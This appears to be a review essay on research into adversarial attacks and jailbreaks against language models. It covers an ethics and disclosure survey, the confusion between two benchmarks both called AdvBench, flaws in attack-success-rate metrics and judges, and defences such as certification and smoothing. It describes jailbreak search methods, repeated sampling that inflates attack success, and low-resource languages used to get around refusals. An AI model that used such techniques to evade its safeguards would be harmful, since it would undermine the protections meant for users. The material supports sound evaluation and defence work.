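Lent and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the ACL's online archive, for "security" and the names of several kinds of attack, and selected 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024. Of these, 33 are about adversarial attacks and 33 are about backdoors, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training so that a hidden signal later makes it misbehave. The other 14 are about reconstructing private text from the numbers a model uses to represent it. They checked each paper for discussion of ethics, mention of misuse, signs that the researchers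 had notified the maker of the attacked system, and code that others could download. Their paper-by-paper results give the following totals.

| Subject | Papers | No discussion of ethics | Possible misuse mentioned | No usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks | 33 | 22 | 8 | 10 |
| Backdoors | 33 | 9 | 19 | 12 |
| Data reconstruction | 14 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| All | 80 | 41 | 30 | 29 |

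The last column, 36% of the sample, includes papers that link to an empty or missing code repository.

Papers on adversarial attacks were much less likely to discuss ethics than papers on backdoors. None of the five papers on adversarial attacks from 2019 and 2020 did so. From 2021 to 2024 the share was about 40% each year (four of ten, two of five, two of five, and three of eight). The samples are small, but the share did not rise after 2021, even though chat models came into wide use during that time.

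The researchers who did discuss harm disagreed about it. Some who proposed defences wrote that their work carried no risk or that nobody could misuse it. Others warned that attackers could study a published defence to find a way around it.

English appears in 97% of the papers. Only one deals with a language that Lent and colleagues consider truly low-resource, Tibetan, which has little digital text for training models. This gap matters more for chat models than it did for older programs. A translation system that works badly in a minority language mainly affects the people who speak it, but if a chat model refuses less reliably in one language, anyone may be able to use that language to get around its refusals.

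None of the 80 papers reports a coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the security custom of telling a system's maker about a weakness before publishing it so the maker has time to fix it. Lent and colleagues recommend 60 to 90 days' notice.

The choice of targets explains part of this. Most of the papers attacked or defended older research models such as BERT and RoBERTa, or small networks that the researchers had trained themselves. A team whose own sentiment classifier mislabels a film review has nobody else to warn. But Lent and colleagues point out that people still use official versions of BERT and RoBERTa from Google and Meta. The papers that tested newer commercial models, such as OpenAI's, also did not say whether their authors had contacted the company.

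The survey shows only what researchers wrote down, and some may have contacted a company without mentioning it. It also probably missed many papers whose authors treat a model's mistakes as bugs, since the search required the word "security". Lent and colleagues left out preprints, giving the paper by Zou and colleagues as an example, because they wanted peer-reviewed claims. Their figures therefore describe NLP conferences and provide little evidence about how jailbreak researchers behave.

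### Warning the companies first

Before publishing, Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They then released their method and code but kept complete attack prompts out of the paper. They reasoned that any dedicated team would eventually have found the technique. Many handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating, so they thought the added harm would be small for the time being. They expected the examples in the paper to stop working after they warned the companies, but did not know whether anyone could adequately fix the underlying weakness.

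This is a general difficulty with disclosure for language models. A software company can often repair a flaw by changing a few lines of code, but Lent and colleagues note that a flaw in a model may come from its training. Retraining can be too expensive, so the developer may have to accept the risk or tell users how to limit it.

Other researchers made different choices about what to release. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, studied how further training can undo a model's refusals. They kept their own set of harmful requests private but repeated the tests on the public set from Zou and colleagues so that others could compare results. Lent and colleagues single out a 2024 paper by Nicholas Carlini and others, on extracting part of a commercial language model, as a good example of disclosure. Carlini and his colleagues told OpenAI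 and published only after the company had responded and reduced the risk.

These are individual cases, and there seems to be no survey of jailbreak papers like the one for NLP. Comparing 80 papers that report no disclosure with a few prominent ones that do could easily exaggerate the difference between the fields. Disclosure may also depend more on the target than on the researchers' training. A company that runs a chat service has users to protect and usually a channel for bug reports, while an old research model may have no one maintaining it.

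### Two datasets called AdvBench

Chen and colleagues released Advbench in 2022 alongside their case for realistic attackers. It collects the ten datasets they had used to test detectors of spam, toxic comments and similar content. In July 2023, Zou and colleagues released an unrelated benchmark called AdvBench, with a capital B. One part is a list of harmful strings that an attacker tries to make a chat model reproduce exactly. The other is a list of 520 harmful requests, and an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to carry out the request. Zou and colleagues wrote 100 strings and 50 requests themselves, then used a language model without the usual restrictions to produce more, giving it five handwritten examples for each batch of ten.

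Zou and colleagues say they needed a new benchmark, AdvBench, because existing ones tested whether attacks could fool a model on specific tasks, such as sentiment analysis or entailment. They cite Adversarial GLUE and the newer PromptBench, but not the earlier Advbench by Chen and colleagues, which would have been no use to them because a test of spam detection does not measure refusals. They may not have known that the name was taken.

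They did know a good deal of NLP research. About ten of their 49 references are to work on attacking language models or text classifiers, including the papers by Jia and Liang, Ebrahimi and colleagues, Alzantot and colleagues, and Wallace and colleagues. But they don't cite TextFooler, the TextAttack library, or the studies by Morris and colleagues and by Hauser and colleagues on whether altered texts keep their meaning.

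This omission was reasonable for their purposes. They mention that attacks on classifiers must not change the correct answer, and count the lack of this constraint as an advantage of jailbreaks. They also suspect that this older work helps explain why nobody had built a reliable automatic jailbreak before. NLP researchers had concentrated on classifiers, where the main difficulty was staying close to the original text, and where fooling a model with unreadable text proved little.

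Both datasets remained in use under the same name. *JailbreakBench* takes 18% of its 100 harmful requests from the 2023 set, and *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the name AdvBench for that set. In *Q-FAKER*, however, Na, Choi and Lee (2025) use Advbench to mean the 2022 collection, on which they test an attack on classifiers. They also cite Zou and colleagues as an example of attacks on models that generate text, which they say their own paper does not address.

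A reader who knows only one of the two meanings could easily misunderstand a paper on adversarial robustness. At least one paper blurs the distinction. *Human-Interpretable Adversarial Prompt Attack on Large Language Models with Situational Context* (Das, Raff and Gaur, 2024) describes the 2022 collection as work on the security of large language models, although Chen and colleagues built it to test detectors of spam and other unwanted text. The paper credits the right authors, so this may be loose wording rather than a mix-up. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens.

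### People and papers in both fields

Some researchers have moved between these subjects for years. Daniel Lowd co-wrote the 2005 study of good-word attacks on spam filters, the HotFlip paper of 2017 and a 2023 paper on backdoors. Eric Wallace led the 2019 work on universal triggers, which Lent and colleagues included in their sample, and later co-wrote the paper on extracting part of a commercial model. In the Stanford lecture *Security and Privacy in NLP*, Wallace proposed "attacker-centered NLP" as a counterpart to human-centred NLP.

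Both fields have reason to study classifiers that screen for harmful content, because their inputs have correct labels, as in sentiment classification, and their mistakes matter for safety. In *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) review both literatures, from Belinkov and Bisk's work on misspellings to Perez and colleagues' work on red teaming. They used the TextAttack library to run some of their attacks on Perspective API, a freely available classifier of toxic comments.

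Lal and colleagues wanted attacks that fooled the classifier and also introduced a new type of abuse, for example by turning an insult into an attack on someone's identity. Replacing words with synonyms fooled it less than 10% of the time. A program that used GPT-2 to rewrite comments fooled it 35% to 48% of the time but mostly produced known types of abuse. The best method met both conditions only about 5% of the time. The experiment used only 25 starting comments for each type of abuse. Lal and colleagues did not compare these methods with red teaming, which they considered outside the scope of their problem.

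### Shared institutions

The ACL now has a special interest group for security, SIGSEC. Its founders proposed it on 21 July 2023, the month Zou and colleagues released their preprint. By that November, SIGSEC was holding online talks, including one on how much of a text someone can recover from its embedding. One of its stated aims is to bridge the information security and computational linguistics communities, a link it says the security community was already pursuing.

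The group held its first workshop in Vienna on 1 August 2025. According to ACL's *The First Workshop on LLM Security* (2025), it received 34 submissions and accepted 16. The ACL's *Proceedings of the First Workshop on LLM Security (LLMSEC)* (2025) contain 15 papers. One tests perturbation robustness by checking whether noise in the text of maths problems makes language models give wrong answers. Judging by their titles, about ten others are about jailbreaks, guard models or other safeguards. So most of the papers at NLP researchers' own security workshop were about the kind of robustness that concerns AI safety.

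The organisers of LLMSEC also tried to attract people who defend working systems. They wrote that companies see and stop advanced attacks quickly but do not share the details, while academics discover new classes of attack and analyse them in depth. They therefore invited short "war stories" in their call for papers, which did not have to include new measurements.

Leon Derczynski, the group's president, works on language model security at the chip company NVIDIA and on NLP at the IT University of Copenhagen. He and Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA, who gave one of the workshop's keynote talks, co-wrote the survey with Lent and others. The best evidence that NLP had not adopted the customs of cybersecurity therefore comes partly from people trying to change this. Lent and colleagues published their verdict on each of the 80 papers, so anyone can check it.

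In March 2026, the ACL Anthology page for the Special Interest Group for Security still listed only the 2025 workshop. The group describes its workshop as annual, but a summer 2026 meeting would not have been listed yet.

Several other meetings cover both subjects. The *Fifth Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* (TrustNLP), held at NAACL in 2025, invited work on safe language models alongside fairness, privacy and transparency. The series published the Tibetan paper in 2023. Dagstuhl's *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models* describes a seminar intended to bring together leading researchers in AI, security, privacy and NLP. *Foundations of Language Model Security*, held at the European machine-learning conference EurIPS, included a talk by Heather Lent on the ethics survey. The SeT-LLM workshop at KDD, a data-mining conference held in South Korea in August 2026, invited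 papers on jailbreaks and on adversarial attacks and defences in a single call.

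## Two quantities called attack success rate

Both fields use the name AdvBench, and both usually report their results as an attack success rate (ASR). But the two rates count different things and tend to be wrong for different reasons.

### Changed labels

In research on altered text, the ASR is the share of texts for which an attack finds a change that fools the model. Morris and colleagues use the term this way and distinguish it from accuracy after attack, which is the accuracy the model has left once the attack has made all its successful changes. The attack starts only from texts that the model classifies correctly, since there is no point in attacking a mistake. If the model gets $C$ of $N$ texts right and the attack changes the label of $S$ of those, then

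$$\text{ASR} = \frac{S}{C}, \qquad \text{accuracy after attack} = \frac{C-S}{N}.$$

In an invented example, a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly, and an attack changes its label on 720 of those 900. The ASR is 720/900, or 80%. The classifier still labels 180 of the 1,000 reviews correctly, so its accuracy after attack is 18%.

ASR and accuracy after attack can lead to different conclusions about which model is better. Suppose a weaker classifier gets 600 of 1,000 reviews right, and the attack changes 420 of those predictions. Its ASR is 70%, which makes it look more robust than the first classifier, but both have 18% accuracy after attack.

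Suppose that people read the 720 altered reviews from the first example and find that only 144 kept their meaning. If only those count as successes, the ASR falls from 80% to 16% and accuracy after attack rises from 18% to 75.6%, even though the classifier and the attack haven't changed. The hypothetical share of valid changes, one in five, is at the low end of what Chen and colleagues found for real attacks. The corrected figures may slightly overstate the classifier's robustness, because they count it as right on the other 576 reviews, where a search limited to valid changes might have found some that worked.

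### Fulfilled requests

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, give a formal definition of the ASR for jailbreaks. For a harmful behaviour $y$, an attack method $g$ writes $N$ test prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$. The model $f$ replies to each with up to $T$ tokens, and a judge $c$ returns 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if not:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y, g, f) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f_T(x_i), y).$$

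Nothing here corresponds to the number of correct answers $C$, so the score depends entirely on the prompts and the judge.

Many papers count harmful requests instead of prompts, and count a request as fulfilled if any of several attempts works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the term misleading because it suggests a share of attacks, when the number is usually a share of the attacker's goals. Researchers can raise the number just by allowing more attempts per goal.

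If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^K.$$

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. How fast the attack success rate (ASR) climbs also depends on how the chances are spread over the requests. If one model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time to every request, and another always complies with one request in a hundred and never with the rest, both have an ASR of 1% on a single attempt. After a hundred attempts per request, the first model's ASR is 63% and the second's is still 1%.

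Chouldechova and colleagues found that this had distorted a published comparison. A 2023 paper reported an ASR of 89% for its own method against a version of Meta's Llama 2, compared with 31% for the attack by Zou and colleagues. The 89% came from drawing 392 answers per request, using different settings for how the model picks its words, and keeping the answer that a scoring model rated highest, whereas the 31% came from drawing one answer per request. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

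To test whether the settings mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 answers per request under each of the 49 settings. The success rate for a single answer stayed around 20%, except at the most random settings. The rate for at least one success in 49 rose as the settings became more random, because more requests moved from almost no chance of success to a small one. So the high score came from combining randomness with many tries.

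They liken the original claim to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Their first condition for comparing success rates, conceptual coherence, is that both rates estimate quantities it makes sense to compare. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate measures its quantity accurately.

They also tested how often repeating a request works without any jailbreak. They took 160 requests from a large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and gave each one to a small Llama 2 model 50 times, with very random sampling. For 83% of the requests, their judge counted at least one answer as harmful. In the original comparison, the best method scored 88% on this model with about 50 tries, and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

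Some of the 83% probably isn't harmful. One of the "harmful" requests asked how creators of adult content manage their online presence, which breaks no company's rules on any reasonable reading. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one, be borderline for seven, and be clearly allowed for two. Still, as they recommend, anyone who proposes a new jailbreak and measures it over many tries should show that it beats plain repetition.

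Attacks on classifiers also make many attempts, and an attack counts as successful if any one of them changes the label. ASR in NLP has therefore always reflected the best of many attempts, but papers usually report the number of queries alongside it.

### From refusal phrases to model judges

The simplest way to judge an attack is to check the model's reply for refusal phrases, such as apologies and statements that it can't help. If the reply contains none of them, the attack counts as a success. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, notes that early studies often used this method and that others used filters designed for toxic language. Neither method measures whether the attacker got what they asked for. A reply can contain no refusal phrases and still say nothing useful, and a toxicity filter can miss dangerous instructions written in polite language.

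Phrase lists can also miss refusals because of punctuation. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) used a list with only straight apostrophes, so at least 80 of the 472 responses it counted as successes were refusals with curly apostrophes.

In 2024, three groups released benchmarks meant to replace such improvised scoring. Mazeika and colleagues had found at least nine ways of evaluating attacks in earlier papers. Under phrase matching, changing the maximum reply length shifted the ASR by up to 30%. For their benchmark, HarmBench, they wrote 510 harmful behaviours, fixed the length of replies at 512 tokens, and trained a version of Llama 2 to act as the judge. They checked that the judge could handle awkward cases, such as a model that first refuses and then complies.

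They also counted a reply as a success if the model tried to do what the attacker wanted, even if it did it badly, so a malicious program that doesn't run still counts. This separates the model's safety training from its competence. When they ran 18 attack methods on 33 models under these rules, no attack worked on every model and no model resisted every attack. Within each family of models, larger ones were no more robust than smaller ones, contrary to the trend Ganguli and colleagues had reported.

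Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, made the opposite choice and scored how useful the answer was. They had tried to reproduce an attack with a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 and found the answers mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their judge is a language model that decides whether a reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

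"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the two ratings run from 0 to 1. If a model agrees to help but its answer is rated 0.25 for specificity and 0.5 for convincingness, the score is 0.375. The same answer would count as a complete success under a phrase list.

Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On the scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overstated success by 0.484 on average. It also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order (its rank correlation with the human ratings was −0.39). Their own judge overstated success by 0.012 and had a rank correlation of 0.85. The HarmBench classifier was nearly as good, at 0.013 and 0.82.

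The gap exists partly because jailbreaks tend to make answers worse. To separate ability from willingness, Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to a model without safety training, which would answer harmful requests anyway. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to lower the quality of this model's answers, as well as GPT-4o's score on harmless exam questions. An attack can therefore rank higher on a measure based on refusals while giving the attacker less useful answers.

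Neither definition is right for every purpose. If an attack succeeds only when the output is useful, a model too weak to write a working program looks safe. That makes sense for estimating how much harm the model can do now, but it misleads someone who wants to know whether refusal training worked. Counting every attempt to comply as a success is better for testing refusal training, but it can overstate the harm a weak model can do.

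The third benchmark, *JailbreakBench*, collected the prompts, replies and verdicts behind published scores so that others could judge the replies again. It paired each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, to catch models that refuse too much. It also compared six judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 prompts and replies. The table gives the results for five of the six judges.

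| Judge | Agreed with experts | Harmless replies flagged | Harmful replies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard, a guard model | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4 with instructions | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 70B with instructions | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

### When the judge is wrong

A judge that agrees with experts 90% of the time can still give a badly wrong success rate. If the true rate is $\alpha$, the judge catches a share $\mathrm{TPR}$ (the true positive rate) of harmful replies, and it wrongly flags a share $\mathrm{FPR}$ (the false positive rate) of harmless ones, then Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measurement is

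$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \mathrm{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha).$$

In another invented example, 50 of 1,000 replies are actually harmful. The judge flags 90% of harmful replies and 10% of harmless ones, much like GPT-4 in the table. It therefore flags 45 of the 50 harmful replies and 95 of the 950 harmless ones. The true rate is 5%, but the measured rate is 14%, and about two thirds of the replies counted as successes are harmless. If a better attack doubled the true rate to 10%, the measured rate would rise only to 18%.

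Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation for $\alpha$:

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}} = \frac{0.14 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.05.$$

This mistake is similar to the earlier one about altered reviews, except that it concerns the output instead of the input. Jailbreak tests can also go wrong at the input, because a request that breaks no rule makes the test invalid whatever the model replies. In both fields, careless checking usually makes attacks look stronger than they are.

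More attempts make this worse because every extra reply gives the judge another chance to flag a harmless reply, as Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*. Suppose a model never says anything harmful and the judge wrongly flags 10% of its replies at random. If one flagged reply counts as a success, ten tries per request give an ASR of 65%. A synonym attack benefits similarly, because a long search against an imperfect check on meaning tends to find cases the check gets wrong.

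The correction above works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate for every model and attack, and often it doesn't. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each give harmful replies half the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of the replies from either. If the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, that system's measured ASR is 46%. If it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second system, the measured ASR is 60%. They also mention a real case in which two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made that error with other models.

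*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives the most negative assessment of judges. People labelled 6,642 replies that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful. The replies came from four openly available models under five kinds of attack, including plain requests. People agreed that only 1,437 of them (22%) were harmful, even though they counted partial compliance as harm. Four other judges did little better than guessing on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On replies to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another.

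The researchers then multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of flagged replies that were really harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate, which can make up to 10,000 attempts per request, dropped to last place.

The study left out every reply that the first judge had passed as safe, including the plain refusals that make up most replies and are easy to recognise. Its results therefore show that judges are bad at classifying doubtful cases, not that they are wrong half the time in ordinary use. Doubtful cases matter most when an attack succeeds rarely or makes many attempts. The study can't show how many harmful replies the first judge missed.

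Mu tested six judging methods on two sets of human-labelled replies and reached a more favourable result. The best method, JADES, splits each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It matched the human labels for 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, compared with 89.5% and 93.0% for StrongREJECT. The team behind JADES also built the first set, which may have raised the method's score there.

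JailbreakBench's method judged about 85.5% of the second set correctly, but a judge that always answered "failed" would have scored 78%, because only 73 of the 330 replies were successful jailbreaks. More than a third of the replies that the method flagged as successful were not. Mu also found the HarmBench classifier more accurate than JailbreakBench's method, the reverse of what JailbreakBench had found. The two studies tested different replies, and Mu used a different language model to carry out JailbreakBench's instructions. Researchers still cannot assume that any one judge is best for a new attack.

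### Rankings that change with the score

Niloy and Rahaman give an example of how this affects comparisons between models. They gave each of seven small models 250 adversarial prompts, then scored the replies with both the faulty phrase list and a language model that judged their content. The language model separated harmful replies with usable content from those whose content was only partial or heavily qualified.

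| Model | Phrase list | Partly or fully harmful | Fully harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.4% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |

Llama 3.1 8B is the most vulnerable of the seven models by the first measure and the least vulnerable by the last. Much of this difference is due to apostrophes, which caused the phrase list to miss at least 49 refusals among the model's 102 apparent successes. Without those 49, its rate would be about 21%. The problem isn't visible in the averages over all models, which are 27.0% for the phrase list and 29.1% for the broader content score.

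Niloy and Rahaman rightly call their main results provisional. They had not checked the content judge against human labels, the judge read only the first 500 characters of each reply, and a first check by a non-expert found much less harm than the judge did. The table is therefore poor evidence about which model is safest, but better evidence that the answer depends on the judge.

Beyer and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement on a much larger scale. They had the HarmBench classifier and a StrongREJECT judge score more than five million replies. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25% for individual attacks and up to 24% for individual models.

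They list several other reasons to distrust small differences between published scores. One is that tests often use only 100 to 500 requests. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, so a rival attack that scores 55% may be no better. Another is that small differences in software can change the score. They ran the attack by Zou and colleagues on one Llama model with minor changes that research teams might make without mentioning them, such as how they format a conversation or round the model's parameters. The ASR varied between 71% and 85%. It fell to 47% when they left out the standard system message, the text that a developer places before the conversation.

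They advise researchers to use more than one judge, report uncertainty, and check perhaps 100 replies by hand for every new attack or defence. They also give the case against their position. Attacks on language models take so much computing that larger tests would shut out many university groups, and a small test is enough to detect a large effect. Other parts of machine learning have progressed quickly with flawed measures. These are reasonable arguments for quick experiments, but they don't help someone choosing between two models whose scores are ten points apart.

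### Companion scores

ASR does not measure how much work an attack took or how good its results were, so both fields report other numbers with it. For altered text, these are usually the percentage of words changed, the similarity between the original and altered text, and the number of queries. The first two check validity only indirectly.

For jailbreaks, the corresponding score describes the model's answer. StrongREJECT measures severity with ratings, while Niloy and Rahaman separately count fully harmful replies. They counted 2.6% of replies as fully harmful, compared with 29.1% on their main measure.

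Both fields count queries, but for jailbreaks the count can be a poor measure of effort. By default, the attack by Zou and colleagues runs a model about 256,000 times to prepare one prompt, then tests that prompt with a single reply. Another attack uses up to 60 replies from the target model and as many from a second model that writes the prompts. The first attack takes a lot of computing but needs little contact with the target. The second takes less, but Beyer and colleagues note that a company might notice someone sending many similar requests. They suggest comparing attacks at a fixed budget or a fixed success rate, and mention computing time, money and arithmetic operations as possible measures. On an early version of JailbreakBench's public leaderboard, the average number of queries listed for attacks on one defended model ranged from 25 to 12.8 million.

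Such figures are still uncommon. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, counted 20 out of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys that measured jailbreak attacks by ASR alone. They propose adding the tokens and time an attack uses, and how well it transfers from one model to another. They also measure how concentrated its successes are. Add up the attack's success rates on $N$ models, and let $s_i$ be the fraction of that sum that comes from model $i$. The index is then

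$$s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_N^2.$$

With ten models, it is 0.1 if the attack works equally well on all of them and 1 if it works on only one.

Two of the attacks that Xu and colleagues tested on ten models had similar average success rates, about 58% and 61%. The first succeeded more than 90% of the time on six models and at most 5% of the time on the other four, so its average would have overstated the threat to those four. Its index was 0.16. The second succeeded between 25% and 80% of the time on every model, and its index was 0.11.

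## Methods carried from one field to the other

A low attack success rate can mean that a model is robust or that the attack was weak. When Carlini and colleagues tried existing NLP attacks on chat models in 2023, they had to find out which explanation was correct.

### Search methods

"Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?" tested two white-box attacks, ARCA and GBDA. It left out HotFlip and universal triggers because ARCA generalises their gradient searches and outperforms them. Each test began with a harmless conversation. The attacker could add up to 30 tokens to the user's message, and succeeded if the model then produced a chosen piece of toxic text, one to three tokens long.

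| Model | Safety training | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | 84% | 16% |
| LLaMA, trained to chat | No | 61% | 10% |
| Vicuna, a version of LLaMA | Yes | 8% | 1% |

The figures above, which seem to show that Vicuna's safety training worked, are for tokens added after the user's question. When the tokens came before the question, ARCA succeeded 67% of the time on GPT-2, 2% on LLaMA and 6% on Vicuna. LLaMA had no safety training and resisted at least as well as Vicuna, so something other than safety training must have been stopping the attack.

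Carlini and colleagues then ran both attacks on problems they knew had solutions. They took passages from Wikipedia and tried putting every short sequence of tokens in front of each one, or a million random sequences when there were too many to try them all. Usually the sequence made no difference to what GPT-2 predicted next. After "Barack", for example, it nearly always predicts "Obama". But if the text before "Barack" contains an opening bracket, GPT-2 may predict a closing bracket instead. The researchers picked continuations that came up about once in a million and tested whether each attack could find any sequence that produced them.

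ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. An attack that misses most of the solutions known to exist can't show that Vicuna has none. Carlini and colleagues did not blame the attacks, which mostly worked as their designers intended. Controlling the model's reply is harder in the chat setting because a fixed marker separates it from the attacker's text.

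The evidence that Vicuna was vulnerable came from chat models that also accept images, not from the check. The ordinary gradient methods from image research work on pixels, and images altered this way made every such model tested produce the chosen toxic text every time. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would do the same.

In July 2023 Zou and colleagues built such an attack by extending an NLP search method. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) traces the attack to a 2020 method by Shin and colleagues and describes it as a mixture of gradient guidance and random search. In that paper's tests, the attack succeeded 79% of the time on Vicuna and 96% on Guanaco, the two models used to prepare it, and 70%, 12% and 4% of the time on three other models. The Vicuna figure isn't comparable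 with ARCA's 8% because the goals were different. This is still the clearest case of an NLP method working in AI safety, though it worked only after being strengthened.

### Certificates for word substitutions

The history of defences is more complicated, partly because many came to both fields from research on images. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) sorts NLP defences into three main groups: training on attacks (the most common), detecting or correcting perturbations, and certification.

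A certificate is a proof that no change from a stated set alters the model's answer to a particular input. Two years after their work on distracting sentences, Robin Jia and Percy Liang helped to produce such proofs for text. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, gave every word in a text a list of allowed substitutes and let the attacker replace as many words as they liked. If $S(x, i)$ is the list for the $i$-th word, including the word itself, the set of permitted texts is

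$$B(x) = \{\tilde{x} : \tilde{x}_i \in S(x, i) \text{ for every } i\}.$$

In the film review data that Jia and colleagues used, this set contains $10^{31}$ texts for the median review and $10^{271}$ for the largest. That is too many to test one by one, so they used interval bound propagation, a technique from image research that calculates limits on the model's output for the whole set at once.

The toy sentiment classifier used earlier to explain HotFlip shows how this works. It scores each word as twice its first number minus its second, and calls a review positive if the total is above zero. In "a pleasing film", only "pleasing" counts, with the numbers (0.6, 0.2). Suppose the allowed substitutes are "enjoyable" (0.7, 0.1) and "satisfying" (0.3, 0.4). Whichever word the attacker picks, the first number lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.1 and 0.4. The score therefore can't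 be lower than

$$2 \times 0.3 - 0.4 = 0.2,$$

which is above zero, so the review is certified as positive. In a longer review, the lowest contributions of the individual words simply add up. The work grows with the number of words, not with the number of combinations.

However, the limits can be wider than necessary. Suppose the two substitutes were (0.3, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.9). They would score 0.4 and 0.5, so neither would change the label. But the calculation also includes a nonexistent word with the numbers (0.3, 0.9), which would score −0.3, so the certificate fails. In a network with many layers, this excess width grows from layer to layer. Jia and colleagues kept it small by training the model on a weighted sum of its ordinary loss and the upper limit on its loss.

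Under attack, their models classified 75% of long film reviews correctly, compared with 8% after normal training and 35% after training with randomly altered examples. On an entailment test, the figures were 75%, 41% and 71%. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) extends certificates to letter changes and reports that checking every permitted change exposed weaknesses in models trained on attacks.

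These were small models by later standards. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that with BERT the intervals became too loose to use. The guarantee also covers only the listed substitutions, so a certified model may still fail on a typo or an added sentence. It also assumes that those substitutions preserve the meaning. Jia and colleagues adapted their lists from the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, which often changed it. If a substitution turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one, the certificate guarantees that the model will still classify the review as favourable, which is now wrong.

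In a jailbreak the attacker may write anything. The difficulty is the variety of possible prompts rather than their number. The method can handle $10^{271}$ reviews because the substitutes for a word have similar embeddings, which keeps the intervals narrow. If any word in the vocabulary is allowed at every position, the intervals are too wide to prove anything. In the toy example, "dreadful" would be allowed too, and the label ought to change. A useful certificate for a chat model would have to guarantee that no prompt leads to a harmful answer, and there is no small set of similar inputs to start from.

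### Random edits and a vote

Smoothing needs only a model's outputs, so it can be applied to models too deep for interval methods. An attacker chooses the altered words carefully, so further random changes will probably undo their effect. SAFER, a 2020 defence for classifiers, makes many copies of a text, replaces random words with synonyms in each, and combines the predictions.

SAFER was not very effective against the standard attacks. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) compared defences for a BERT classifier of short film reviews. The TextFooler attack failed on 4.8% of reviews without a defence and on 8.7% with SAFER, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 92.4% to 89.3%. In the 2022 paper on causal intervention, a stronger setting of SAFER lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 96% to 82%. Another defence deletes random parts of the text instead.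 It helped with classifying news by topic, which a reader can recognise from almost any part of a story, but on an entailment test it cut accuracy on unaltered text from 83.5% to 41.4%.

*SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) brought to chat models an idea that had come by way of computer vision. The defence makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a small percentage of the characters in each, and collects the model's answers. A judge decides which answers are harmful, and the defence returns one that agrees with the majority. Alexander Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), follows the same path, starting with image classifiers and ending with jailbreaks.

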